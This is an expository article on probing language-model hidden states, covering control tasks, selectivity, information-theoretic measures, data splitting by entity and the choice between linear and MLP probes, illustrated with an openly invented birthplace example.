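# Measuring how accessibly a language model encodes a fact: probe expressivity and information-theoretic measures

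## What a probe reads, and why its accuracy is ambiguous

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, to predict some property of that text. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or factual, such as where a person was born. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* dates the first probes to about 2015, when they predicted linguistic properties from fixed word vectors. Probing has since become a standard way to study what information language models encode. Activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers that nobody can read directly. A probe turns them into predictions that can be scored, but it is harder to determine what the score means for the model.

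### Hidden states, facts and probes

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, or vector, called its input embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer adds both results to the token's existing vector. A hidden state is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Models of this type process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the last token of a name depends on the whole name and anything before it, but not on anything after it.

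An entity attribute is a fact about a named thing that takes one of several values, such as a person's birthplace. To look for one in a language model, researchers run many names through the model with its weights fixed and train a classifier to predict the attribute from the hidden states. They then test the classifier on names left out of training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* for people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages in five language models. They used the hidden state at the last token of each name, training on 80% of the entities and testing on the other 20%.

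The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries for each possible answer. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) writes it as softmax(W*h* + b), where *h* is the hidden state, W holds the weights, and b holds a constant that is added to each sum. The softmax turns the results into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b. An MLP probe adds one or more hidden layers between *h* and the output, so it can compute nonlinear functions of *h*.

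A probe's accuracy depends on the position of the hidden state as well as on the classifier. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2023), trained a model on invented biographies and probed it at several points in each one for facts such as university and employer. High accuracy right after the person's full name means that the name alone is enough to predict the employer. If accuracy rises only near the end of the biography, the prediction may depend on the birthday and university already mentioned.

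These are all attribute probes, which predict the value of the fact. A correctness probe predicts only whether a given answer is, or will be, right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked three models trivia and mathematics questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained probes to predict the mark from the hidden state at the question's final token. A correctness probe can succeed even when a linear attribute probe could not read the birthplace from the same hidden state, perhaps by detecting only that the question is about somebody famous.

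### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of test cases a probe gets right, so it counts a confident answer and a lucky guess the same. Cross-entropy distinguishes them by using the probability *q* that the probe gave to the true value. It is the average of −log₂ *q* over the test cases, measured in bits. If a probe gives the true birthplace a probability of 1/2 for one person and 1/8 for another, the two values are 1 bit and 3 bits, and the cross-entropy is 2 bits.

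Entropy is the lowest average loss open to someone who knows how common each value is and nothing else:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Four equally common birth countries have an entropy of 2 bits. If half the people were born in one country, a quarter in another and an eighth in each of the remaining two, the entropy would be 1.75 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing lowers the entropy of another. For an attribute Y and a hidden state *h*,

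I(Y; *h*) = H(Y) − H(Y | *h*)

where H(Y | *h*) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows *h*. If the hidden state always narrows four equally common countries down to two equally likely ones, 1 bit remains and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Correctness probes are usually reported with a different score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The measure is useful when one outcome is rare. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether a hidden state from a run with step-by-step reasoning, copied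 into a run without it, would recover the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of the states did so on average. A probe that always answered "no" would have been about 83% accurate but had an AUROC of 0.5.

### Two explanations of a high score

Suppose an attribute probe predicts the correct birthplace for most of the people in its test set. The model may have stored the fact, with the hidden state carrying it in a form that a simple classifier can pick up. Alternatively, the probe may have learned from its training labels to predict birthplaces from other information in the hidden state, such as the spelling of a surname. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) made this doubt central to the field. Hewitt's blog post on that work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, gives the example of a camera, which hasn't learned to classify images just because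 a neural network can learn to label its photographs.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports results for MLP probes trained to recover an object's colour from the activations of six language models. The correct colour was among the probe's top ten answers in 82% to 88% of cases. But the same kind of probe scored 88% to 99% on a control task with randomly assigned labels, which it could learn only by memorising, so the high score on colour was no evidence that the activations held the colour.

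Ravfogel and colleagues scored their probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 1/2 if it always comes second. For facts about people, probes on the best layer scored 0.69, averaged over models. But probes on the input embedding of the name's last token, before any layer had run, already scored 0.44. So a good part of the score was available from that token alone, and the layers added the rest.

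Researchers often keep the probe linear because they consider weighted sums too simple to learn the task by themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* still relies on this argument. It has some merit, but a linear probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable parameters for every possible answer, and it may also be able to read cues in a surname.

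### Why mutual information cannot decide

Information theory seems to offer a measure that doesn't depend on a probe, namely the number of bits the hidden state carries about the birthplace. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) worked out the implications of this idea, which are a problem for probing.

Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, which holds that processing a signal can lose information about something else but never add any. For a text X, an attribute Y and any function *c*,

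I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; *c*(X))

A hidden state *h* is a function of the text X, so it carries at most as much information about the birthplace Y as the text does, which means I(Y; *h*) ≤ I(Y; X). If no two texts produce the same hidden state, the text is also a function of the hidden state, though perhaps a very complicated one. The same inequality then applies in reverse, giving I(Y; *h*) ≥ I(Y; X), so the two quantities are equal. The same argument holds for any other property.

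Pimentel and colleagues assumed that hidden states in BERT, which processes a sentence in both directions at once, are unique because two vectors of real numbers are vanishingly unlikely to coincide exactly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved uniqueness for the left-to-right models now in general use, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared 100,000 prompts pair by pair, about five billion comparisons, and found no two with the same state in any model or layer they tested. Someone can still build a model in which different prompts share a state, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, but ordinary training does not produce one.

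Suppose the fact is a named person's birthplace, and the population is a fixed set of 10,000 people with unique names, split equally among four birthplaces. Each name determines a birthplace, so the name carries the full 2 bits of information about the birthplace. By the argument above, so does the hidden state, even in an untrained network with random weights.

This remains true even without a network. Suppose we give each of the 10,000 people a vector of random numbers, which contains nothing about their birthplace. No two vectors coincide, so a table that lists every vector with the right birthplace "decodes" the fact perfectly, and the mutual information is again 2 bits. The table fails only if it leaves people out. If it lists 8,000 of them, it can only guess for the other 2,000, and will be right about a quarter of the time. Mutual information doesn't reflect this failure, because it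 is defined over the whole population, as if every pairing were already known.

Pimentel and colleagues argued that "the representation encodes it" versus "the probe learned it" is a false choice, and that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. This is sound if the goal is to estimate mutual information. A probe's cross-entropy cannot fall below H(Y | *h*), so H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe tightens the bound. But if the hidden state loses no information about the text, the mutual information depends on the text and not on the model. They acknowledged this and urged the field to define *ease of extraction* instead.

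Their own experiments support this. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of its sentence, as a source for predicting parts of speech. In theory, BERT's vectors carry at least as much information as fastText's, because they also identify the word. Yet in Turkish, the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, while the best probe on fastText left only 0.23. They attributed this to finite training data. Their measurements therefore partly reflected how hard it was for a probe to learn to extract the information.

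The gap between the information that is present and what a probe can read also appears within names. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the tokens at and around a given position. At the last token of an entity's name, the probes could no longer reliably identify the preceding tokens, or even that token itself, which did not happen at other kinds of token. If the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues applies, the full name is still present at that position, but a linear probe cannot extract it.

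So the useful question is how accessible a fact is, meaning whether a specified kind of probe can learn to read it from a specified amount of training data. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, similarly want every claim that a model represents something linearly to name the model, the location, the feature and the data. Two measures express accessibility in bits. V-information is the number of bits about the fact that the best probe in a chosen family recovers. Description length, which Voita and Titov (2020) brought to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also accounts for how hard the probe is to learn. Neither measure can establish that the model uses the fact when it answers, because probing only measures whether information is available. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this limit as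 well established.

### A running example

An invented data set of 10,000 people with unique names, 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, makes the measures easier to compare. The attribute to predict is birthplace, which is one of four equally common countries and so has an entropy of 2 bits. A frozen language model processes each name and produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at the name's last token in each of two layers, A and B. At each layer, a linear probe trained on all 8,000 people has a loss of 0.5 bits per label on both the training and test sets.

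The figures in the running example are made up, but their scale is realistic. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, using 8,000 names and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary linear probe trained on four fifths of the names had an error of 0.05 on those names and 0.38 on the rest, on a scale where always guessing the average year scores about 1. A probe with a penalty on large weights had errors of 0.27 and 0.28. The equal losses in the running example therefore assume such a penalty or some other restraint on the probe.

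A loss of 0.5 bits means that the probe typically gives the true country a probability of about 0.71. It also means that the mutual information is at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits, but this bound is of little help because unique names already fix the mutual information at 2 bits for both layers. The probe was not trained on the test people, so memorised labels cannot explain its result on them, but surnames typical of one country could. Equal final losses also do not mean that the country is equally accessible in both layers. One probe might have come close to 0.5 bits after training on a few hundred people, and the other only after several thousand.

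## Splitting the data and testing for memorisation

In the running example, no person appears in both the training set and the test set. Many probing datasets do not have this separation. A corpus repeats the same words thousands of times, and several questions in a set may mention the same person. If these repeats fall in both sets, a probe that memorises a label for each word or person will do well on the test set, even if the hidden states encode only the identity of that word or person.

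### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe reads the hidden state of each word in a sentence and predicts whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on. They counted "run" as one word type, however often it occurs. The control task takes five steps:

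1. List every word type in the data.
2. Draw a random label for each type from the set of real labels. Hewitt and Liang had 45 tags and drew them in proportion to their frequency in the corpus.
3. Give every occurrence of a type its random label, whatever the sentence, in the training and test sets alike.
4. Train a second probe of the same kind, with the same settings, on the same hidden states and the new labels.
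5. Score it on the test set and subtract the result from the real score.

The difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The tag assigned to "run" is random, so a probe can predict it better than chance only if it can identify the word and stored the tag during training.

The hidden states came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that used recurrent networks instead of attention layers. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and an MLP probe with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate at tagging, but the MLP was far better at learning random tags. The table gives percentages for both, with and without restrictions.

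| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise thousands of separate words. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked too, but only at certain strengths, which Hewitt and Liang had to search for.

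Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe's input and hidden layers during training, was the most popular restraint at the time but did not reliably help MLP probes. Early stopping had little effect on tagging, though it raised the selectivity of MLP probes on a second task, finding each word's grammatical parent. Researchers usually use these restraints to close the gap between training and test accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that closing that gap was not enough to prevent memorisation. This makes sense when both sets contain the same words, because labels memorised in training work equally well on both.

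Control accuracy also depends on the hidden states. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, gave each word a random tag and trained the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Control accuracy was lower on the random copy, falling from 49% to 36% for the linear probe and from 70% to 46% for the MLP, even though the probes had the same capacity to memorise. So selectivity fairly compares probes on the same hidden states, but a comparison between layers or models also reflects how easily a probe can identify the word from each one's hidden states. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower tagging accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) and higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer relied more on the word's identity, which is easier to read there.

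Low selectivity is also hard to interpret when the word alone nearly determines the real label. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran control tasks on 25 language models of up to 8 billion parameters. For English, linear probes on early layers identified a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, but selectivity was close to zero. For inflection, such as tense or number, accuracy was 0.9 to 1.0 and selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. "Walked" has the same base form in every sentence, so the real base-form task is itself a lookup from words to labels, and a probe that is good at lookups will do well on both the real and control tasks. Li and Subramani attributed the near-zero selectivity mostly to surface correlations, but acknowledged that differences in task difficulty, such as the much larger number of base forms, could explain part of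 the gap between base forms and inflection. Birthplaces are like base forms in this respect, because a person's country of birth is the same in every sentence.

### From words to people

A control task for birthplaces gives each person a random country. How well a probe can do on it depends on the split, because a stored label helps only with people who were in the training set. If *s* is the share of test items whose person also appeared in training, and the *k* countries are equally common, then

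highest expected control accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*

Suppose each of the 10,000 people in the running example appeared in five sentences, and a researcher randomly assigned 80% of the 50,000 sentences to the training set. The person in a test sentence would be new to the probe only if their other four sentences were also in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So *s* would be 0.9984, and a probe with enough capacity could score 99.9% on random countries.

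An entity-disjoint split puts each person in either the training set or the test set, never both. Then *s* is zero and the ceiling on control accuracy is 25%, which is chance. With 2,000 test people, measured control accuracy will usually fall within two points of that, whether the probe is linear or an MLP with a million weights. Suppose the linear probe in the running example names the right country for 85% of test people at both layers. Its selectivity is 85 − 25 = 60 points at each, and an MLP with the same accuracy would also get 60, however much it could memorise. Selectivity is now accuracy minus chance, so it can no longer rank the probes.

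For numerical facts, such as birth years, the subtraction can mislead. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) defines selectivity for such targets with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A probe fitted to random years tends to do worse on new people than guessing the average, so its R² is negative. Subtracting it makes the selectivity higher than the R² of the probe fitted to the real years.

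Some researchers conclude that an entity-disjoint split makes control tasks unnecessary. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict from a hidden state how many times a given letter occurs in a word. They split the words 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets with no overlap, and argued that a probe that had memorised its training words would perform at chance on new ones.

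This is right about whole words, but two different words can end in the same token, and for whole words the probe read the hidden state at the last token. If that token is "ness", a probe can learn that it usually comes with at least two of the letter *s*, and so beat chance on words that weren't in its training data. Datta and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that new words present new combinations of tokens, but those combinations can still include tokens the probe was trained on. Their separate test on individual tokens does rule out this problem, because no token appeared in more than one set.

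A probe can also learn from the people in the training set that a surname ending in "-sson" suggests Sweden or Iceland, then apply this to the people in the test set. An entity-disjoint split therefore prevents the probe from using memorised answers about particular people, but leaves every cue that people in the two sets share. Some shared cues have to remain, because the probe is supposed to detect any similarity in how the model represents people born in Sweden, but splitting by person cannot separate that similarity from the surname cue.

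A stricter split can remove particular cues. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), which probed for relations between pairs of words such as "body" and "leg", put all forms of a word on the same side of the split and dropped any pair whose words landed on opposite sides. The equivalent for birthplaces is to keep everyone with the same surname together. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) compared five ways of splitting data for predicting the attributes of concepts. Random splits gave high selectivity, but the results were closely tied to the concepts' categories, a sign that the predictions relied on what kind of thing each concept was. Grouping concepts by the similarity of their embeddings weakened that tie while keeping fairly good predictive performance. A lower score on a stricter split may come from the loss of a shortcut, less varied training data, or both.

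The damage from a careless split is hard to predict. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect errors in worked problems, first with variants of the same problem in both the training and test sets, then with all variants of each problem kept in one set. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.003 in all five models. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), by contrast, the data came in near-identical pairs with opposite labels, and a random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe that matched a test example to its training partner then predicted the wrong label, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping pairs together raised it to 0.56, so the first figure was an artefact of the split and would have been a misleading basis for choosing a layer.

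### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need baselines but objected to using control tasks to provide them. A control task always gives a word the same label, so it lacks the ambiguity of the real task, in which the English word "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to a control task is also a table with no learned parameters, which returns the training label for a known word and the most common label for an unknown one. And if learning a language partly means memorising words, they saw no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising.

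The first objection is much weaker for birthplaces, because they don't vary between sentences. The table isn't a problem on an entity-disjoint split, where it contains none of the test people and scores at chance. The defence of memorisation is mistaken because the language model and the probe memorise separately. A language model can encode where somebody was born only by having memorised it, but it did so in its own training, and a control task penalises only what the probe memorised afterwards.

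Their alternative leaves the labels alone and degrades the hidden state. A control function *c* replaces each hidden state *h* with something poorer, such as a fixed vector for the word. The gain is the information lost in the exchange:

gain = I(Y; *h*) − I(Y; *c*(*h*)) = H(Y | *c*(*h*)) − H(Y | *h*)

Neither entropy is known exactly, so Pimentel and colleagues trained a probe on each input and subtracted their cross-entropies. For English parts of speech, the best probe had a loss of 0.23 bits on BERT's hidden states, 0.39 on fastText vectors, and 0.64 on randomly initialised word vectors. BERT's estimated gain is therefore 0.16 bits over fastText and 0.41 bits over the randomly initialised vectors. In six of their eleven languages, including Turkish, the estimated gain over fastText was negative, although the true gain cannot be.

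The running example shows how far the estimate can be from the true gain. Let *c* replace each person's hidden state with an arbitrary random vector of their own. Unique vectors carry the full 2 bits about the birthplace even if they are random, so the true gain is 0 bits. But a probe trained on the vectors of 8,000 people can do no better on the other 2,000 than give each country a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits. The probe on the real hidden states has a loss of 0.5 bits, so the estimated gain is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. All of that comes from what a probe can learn from a limited sample. (With the name's own input embedding in place of the random vector, the same subtraction gives a comparison with a name baseline.)

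### When the two criteria agree

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that control tasks and control functions come to the same thing. They started from an identity that holds for any probe:

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y; *h*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of bits added to the loss because the probe's probabilities *q* differ from the true probabilities *p*. A low loss can come from a hidden state that carries a lot of information or from a probe that has learned the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz took this as a defence of the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected.

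The same identity holds for the random labels of a control task, written Y′ here, and their own divergence KL′. Subtracting one from the other gives

control loss − real loss = I(Y; *h*) − I(Y′; *h*) + [H(Y′) − H(Y)] + [KL′ − KL]

If the random labels are independent of the hidden states, I(Y′; *h*) is zero. The two entropies don't depend on the probe, so this leaves the mutual information plus a constant and the difference between the two divergences. The error in a control function's estimated gain is also a difference between two divergences. If both methods use the same probe settings, the divergence on the real task is the same and cancels, so the two errors differ only by terms that depend on the randomisation and on how common each label is. Zhu and Rudzicz call these terms irrelevant. In the running example, a control task on new people also has a best possible loss of 2 bits, so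 it gives the same 1.5 bits as the control function.

The result assumes that both criteria use cross-entropy, whereas Hewitt and Liang used accuracy. It also assumes that a probe with the same settings fits the real task equally well in both experiments, and that the randomisation is complete. The randomisation is not complete in Hewitt and Liang's control task. A hidden state identifies its word, and the word determines the random tag, so I(Y′; *h*) is far from zero, as the control accuracy of 92.8% shows. The condition also fails for fastText vectors, which carry considerable information about parts of speech. It comes close to holding on an entity-disjoint split, where the random training labels don't help predict the test labels. The equivalence is therefore most secure on such a split, but a random-label control also has the least to detect there.

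Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria, using a multilingual version of BERT. The rank correlation between accuracy-based selectivity and gain in bits was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They reported that the rankings "highly agree" because these correlations were similar to those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion. But those ranged from only 0.06 to 0.18, so a better reading is that the rankings barely agree and that switching from accuracy to bits is enough to change the ranking greatly.

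### Splitting and shuffling in practice

The data should be split by entity before anything else is done. All prompts about a person should be on the same side of the split, even if they use different names, such as Samuel Clemens and Mark Twain. If the fact links two people, as with spouses, both should be on the same side. Choosing the layer and the strength of any penalty requires a third group of people, separate from the training and test sets. A test set can also contain fewer independent cases than examples. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, some tasks had about 80 test examples made from only 10 different inputs, each placed in eight templates, so the uncertainty is closer to that of 10 cases than 80.

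Random labels remain useful on an entity-disjoint split if the researcher ties them to a cue that the training and test sets share. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predicted whether a hidden state copied from a chain of reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, which measured how well a probe could detect position. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserved the success rate there but broke any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

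Surnames can replace positions. If each surname gets a random country, a probe can beat 25% on new people only by reading surnames. A high score therefore means that the probe can read surnames, but not that a probe trained on real birthplaces relies on them. Shuffling the real birthplaces among people with the same surname tests that reliance more directly. If accuracy falls from 85% to 55%, 30 points depend on something besides the surname. This works only if some people with the same surname were born in different countries, because otherwise shuffling changes nothing.

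A simpler control shuffles the training labels across everyone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this without changing the hidden states or the test labels. Test accuracy should then drop to chance, as it did in *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), where probes on 13 models sorted hidden states into three classes. Their accuracy averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real ones. This control is useful for finding errors in the code but is a weak test for memorisation, because a probe that memorised every shuffled label would still score at chance on new people. Even if the same people appeared in both the training and test sets, shuffling row by row would give each person contradictory labels, so test accuracy would not reveal the leak.

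The fit to the shuffled training labels is more informative, because it measures how much the probe can memorise. Shuffled labels have no general pattern to learn, so any training accuracy above chance is memorisation. In 4,096 dimensions, even a linear probe without a penalty may fit random countries for most of the 8,000 training people. With the penalty assumed in the running example, it might reach only 32%, in which case memorisation could not explain most of an 85% accuracy on the real training labels. If an MLP fits 100% of the shuffled labels, its training accuracy on the real ones can't show whether it has learned anything general, and only its score on new people can. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, 72% of the cases in which a probe had learned its training set were memorisation, with the right answer in the top ten for under a tenth of test examples.

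Repeatedly shuffling the labels also shows what score to expect from luck when a researcher reports the best of many layers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) trained probes on 84 examples per comparison and reported the best layer of each model. It then shuffled the labels 1,000 times and chose the best layer again each time. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, the best layer averaged about 0.65 on shuffled labels, and the threshold that one shuffle in twenty exceeded was 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. A score of 0.70 on the real labels would therefore not be good evidence that the probe had found anything. The thresholds will be much closer to 0.5 with thousands of people in the test set, but each shuffled run should still repeat every choice made in the real one, including the layer and the penalty.

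## Choosing a linear or a nonlinear probe

After splitting the data by person, the researcher chooses between a linear probe and a nonlinear one, such as an MLP. A linear probe may fail to read a birthplace that the hidden state holds in a form weighted sums cannot extract, while an MLP probe may succeed by computing the birthplace from other information. Comparing the two helps only if the researcher fits both well, which is harder for linear probes than their simplicity suggests.

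### Five candidates

The common probes all compute a score for each possible answer from the hidden state *h* and predict the answer with the highest score. The table applies them to the running example, with four equally common countries and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. In the formulas, *m* is the average hidden state of the people in the training data who were born in a given country. The weights *w* and *u* and the constant *b* are learned in training for each country, while S, V, A and *c* are the same for all countries.

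| Probe | Score for a country | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | *m*·*h* − ½ *m*·*m* | 16,384 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | *m*·S⁻¹*h* − ½ *m*·S⁻¹*m* | 8,407,040 |
| Logistic regression | *w*·*h* + *b* | 16,388 |
| Low-rank linear probe, rank 2 | *u*·(V*h*) + *b* | 8,204 |
| MLP, 128 hidden units | *u*·ReLU(A*h* + *c*) + *b* | 524,932 |

The first four probes are linear. Difference of means picks the country whose average is nearest to *h*. With only two countries, this reduces to one weighted sum, (*m*₁ − *m*₀)·*h*, hence the name.

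LDA also uses S, the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of *h* vary together among people from the same country. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which *h* varies a lot within a country. Suppose *h* had only two entries, independent and normally distributed, and the averages for two countries differed by 1 in each. If the variance within a country was 100 for the first entry and 1 for the second, difference of means would weight both equally and reach an AUROC of only 0.56, because the first entry is mostly noise. LDA would reach 0.76, so two linear probes can give very different impressions of the same hidden states.

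Logistic regression is the linear probe defined in the first section. Its weights minimise the cross-entropy, usually plus a penalty on the sum of their squares. In many software packages, a parameter C controls the penalty, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty.

A low-rank probe first reduces *h* to a few numbers. This restricts a probe for 45 parts of speech considerably, but it barely restricts a probe for four countries. Only the differences between the four countries' scores matter, so any linear probe for them needs at most three numbers.

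The MLP's ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the two layers of weights would collapse into a single weighted sum.

### For and against linear probes

One argument for linear probes is that if a linear probe can read a fact, the model's next layer could pick it up in one step. Like a linear probe, attention steps and feed-forward networks begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, though they rescale it first.

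Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that if a linear map never sends two inputs to the same output, applying it does not change whether two classes are linearly separable, even if the map also adds a constant. So if no plane separates a layer's representations of people born in one country from those of people born in another, taking more weighted sums will not make them separable. The model would have to apply a nonlinear function first.

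The result applies to the best possible plane, which training may not find. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained logistic regressions to tell true statements from false ones. When they rescaled the hidden states to have equal variance in every direction before training, the AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790. Rescaling should have little effect on how well a plane can separate the statements, but it amplified noisy directions and changed which weights the regularization penalty discouraged.

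The other argument is that a flexible enough probe can find almost anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed this for a related method that translates hidden states into the variables of a proposed algorithm. To test a translation, they replaced one variable with its value from another input and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some translation aligns the two perfectly.

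Their experiments went further than the proof, using the task of completing sentences about two people with the name of the one who receives something. With nonlinear translations, Pythia language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly on test sentences, even though they could not do the task. With linear translations, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only when fully trained, and the match changed during training in much the same way as the model's accuracy.

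An MLP probe carries the same risk as these translations. How serious the risk is depends on the property. A sentence determines the order of the names in it, so a nonlinear map can compute that order from any hidden state that preserves the words. A person's birthplace cannot be computed from their name, so on an entity-disjoint split, an MLP reading an untrained network could do better than chance only through cues such as surnames.

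The argument against linear probes is that a model need not store facts linearly. For example, the properties of chemical elements repeat along the periodic table, which has 18 columns called groups. If a model placed the groups at equal distances around a circle, a linear probe could read the two coordinates of each point perfectly, but it could explain only about 62% of the variance in the group number, because the number jumps from 18 back to 1 where the circle closes. An MLP could recover the number exactly. *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) reports a ring-like arrangement of groups in a plot of hidden states from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 70B.

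### How much a linear probe can fit

A linear probe may be simple, but in 4,096 dimensions it is not weak. A theorem that Cover published in 1965, which Levin (2026) restates in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, gives the number of ways to divide N points into two classes with a plane through the origin. If the points have *n* coordinates and are in general position, meaning that no *n* of them lie in one such plane, the number is

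C(N, *n*) = 2 × [sum of (N−1 choose *k*) for *k* from 0 to *n* − 1]

N points have 2ᴺ possible labellings. For four points in two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 separable labellings out of 16. Adding a constant to the probe lets the line miss the origin and counts as one more dimension, which raises the number to 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no straight line can separate are those that put opposite corners in the same class, a pattern called XOR.

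In the running example, N is 8,000 and *n* is 4,096. The share of labellings that a plane can separate equals the chance of getting at most 4,095 heads in 7,999 coin flips, which is about 98%. So if someone divided the training people into two groups at random, a linear probe without a penalty could almost certainly reproduce the division perfectly. The share is 100% with 4,096 people or fewer, exactly half at 8,192 people (twice the number of dimensions), and about 1% at 8,400.

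For a two-way fact, such as which hemisphere a person was born in, perfect training accuracy is therefore no more informative for a linear probe without a weight penalty than for an MLP. A penalty helps because fitting thousands of arbitrary labels usually takes large, finely balanced weights. Linear probes memorise less than MLPs when examples far outnumber dimensions, but the theorem implies that both can memorise every label in a small data set.

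### Comparisons on correctness and misconceptions

Three studies from 2026 compared linear and MLP probes directly and reached different conclusions, partly because they had such different amounts of data.

Lee and colleagues used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three data sets of ready-made responses, some factual and some not, with at most five training examples per dimension. Projecting onto the difference of means gave an average AUROC of 0.834, and logistic regression with a strong penalty gave 0.952. An MLP with 256 hidden units had an AUROC within 0.002 of that logistic regression's in all nine combinations of model and data set.

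They also tried LDA with shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one to reduce noise. It reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952, so they attributed most of that gap to the difficulty of estimating covariances. The 73% does not measure how much of an MLP's advantage comes from poor estimation, because both ends of the gap are linear probes, and the MLP had no advantage in these data.

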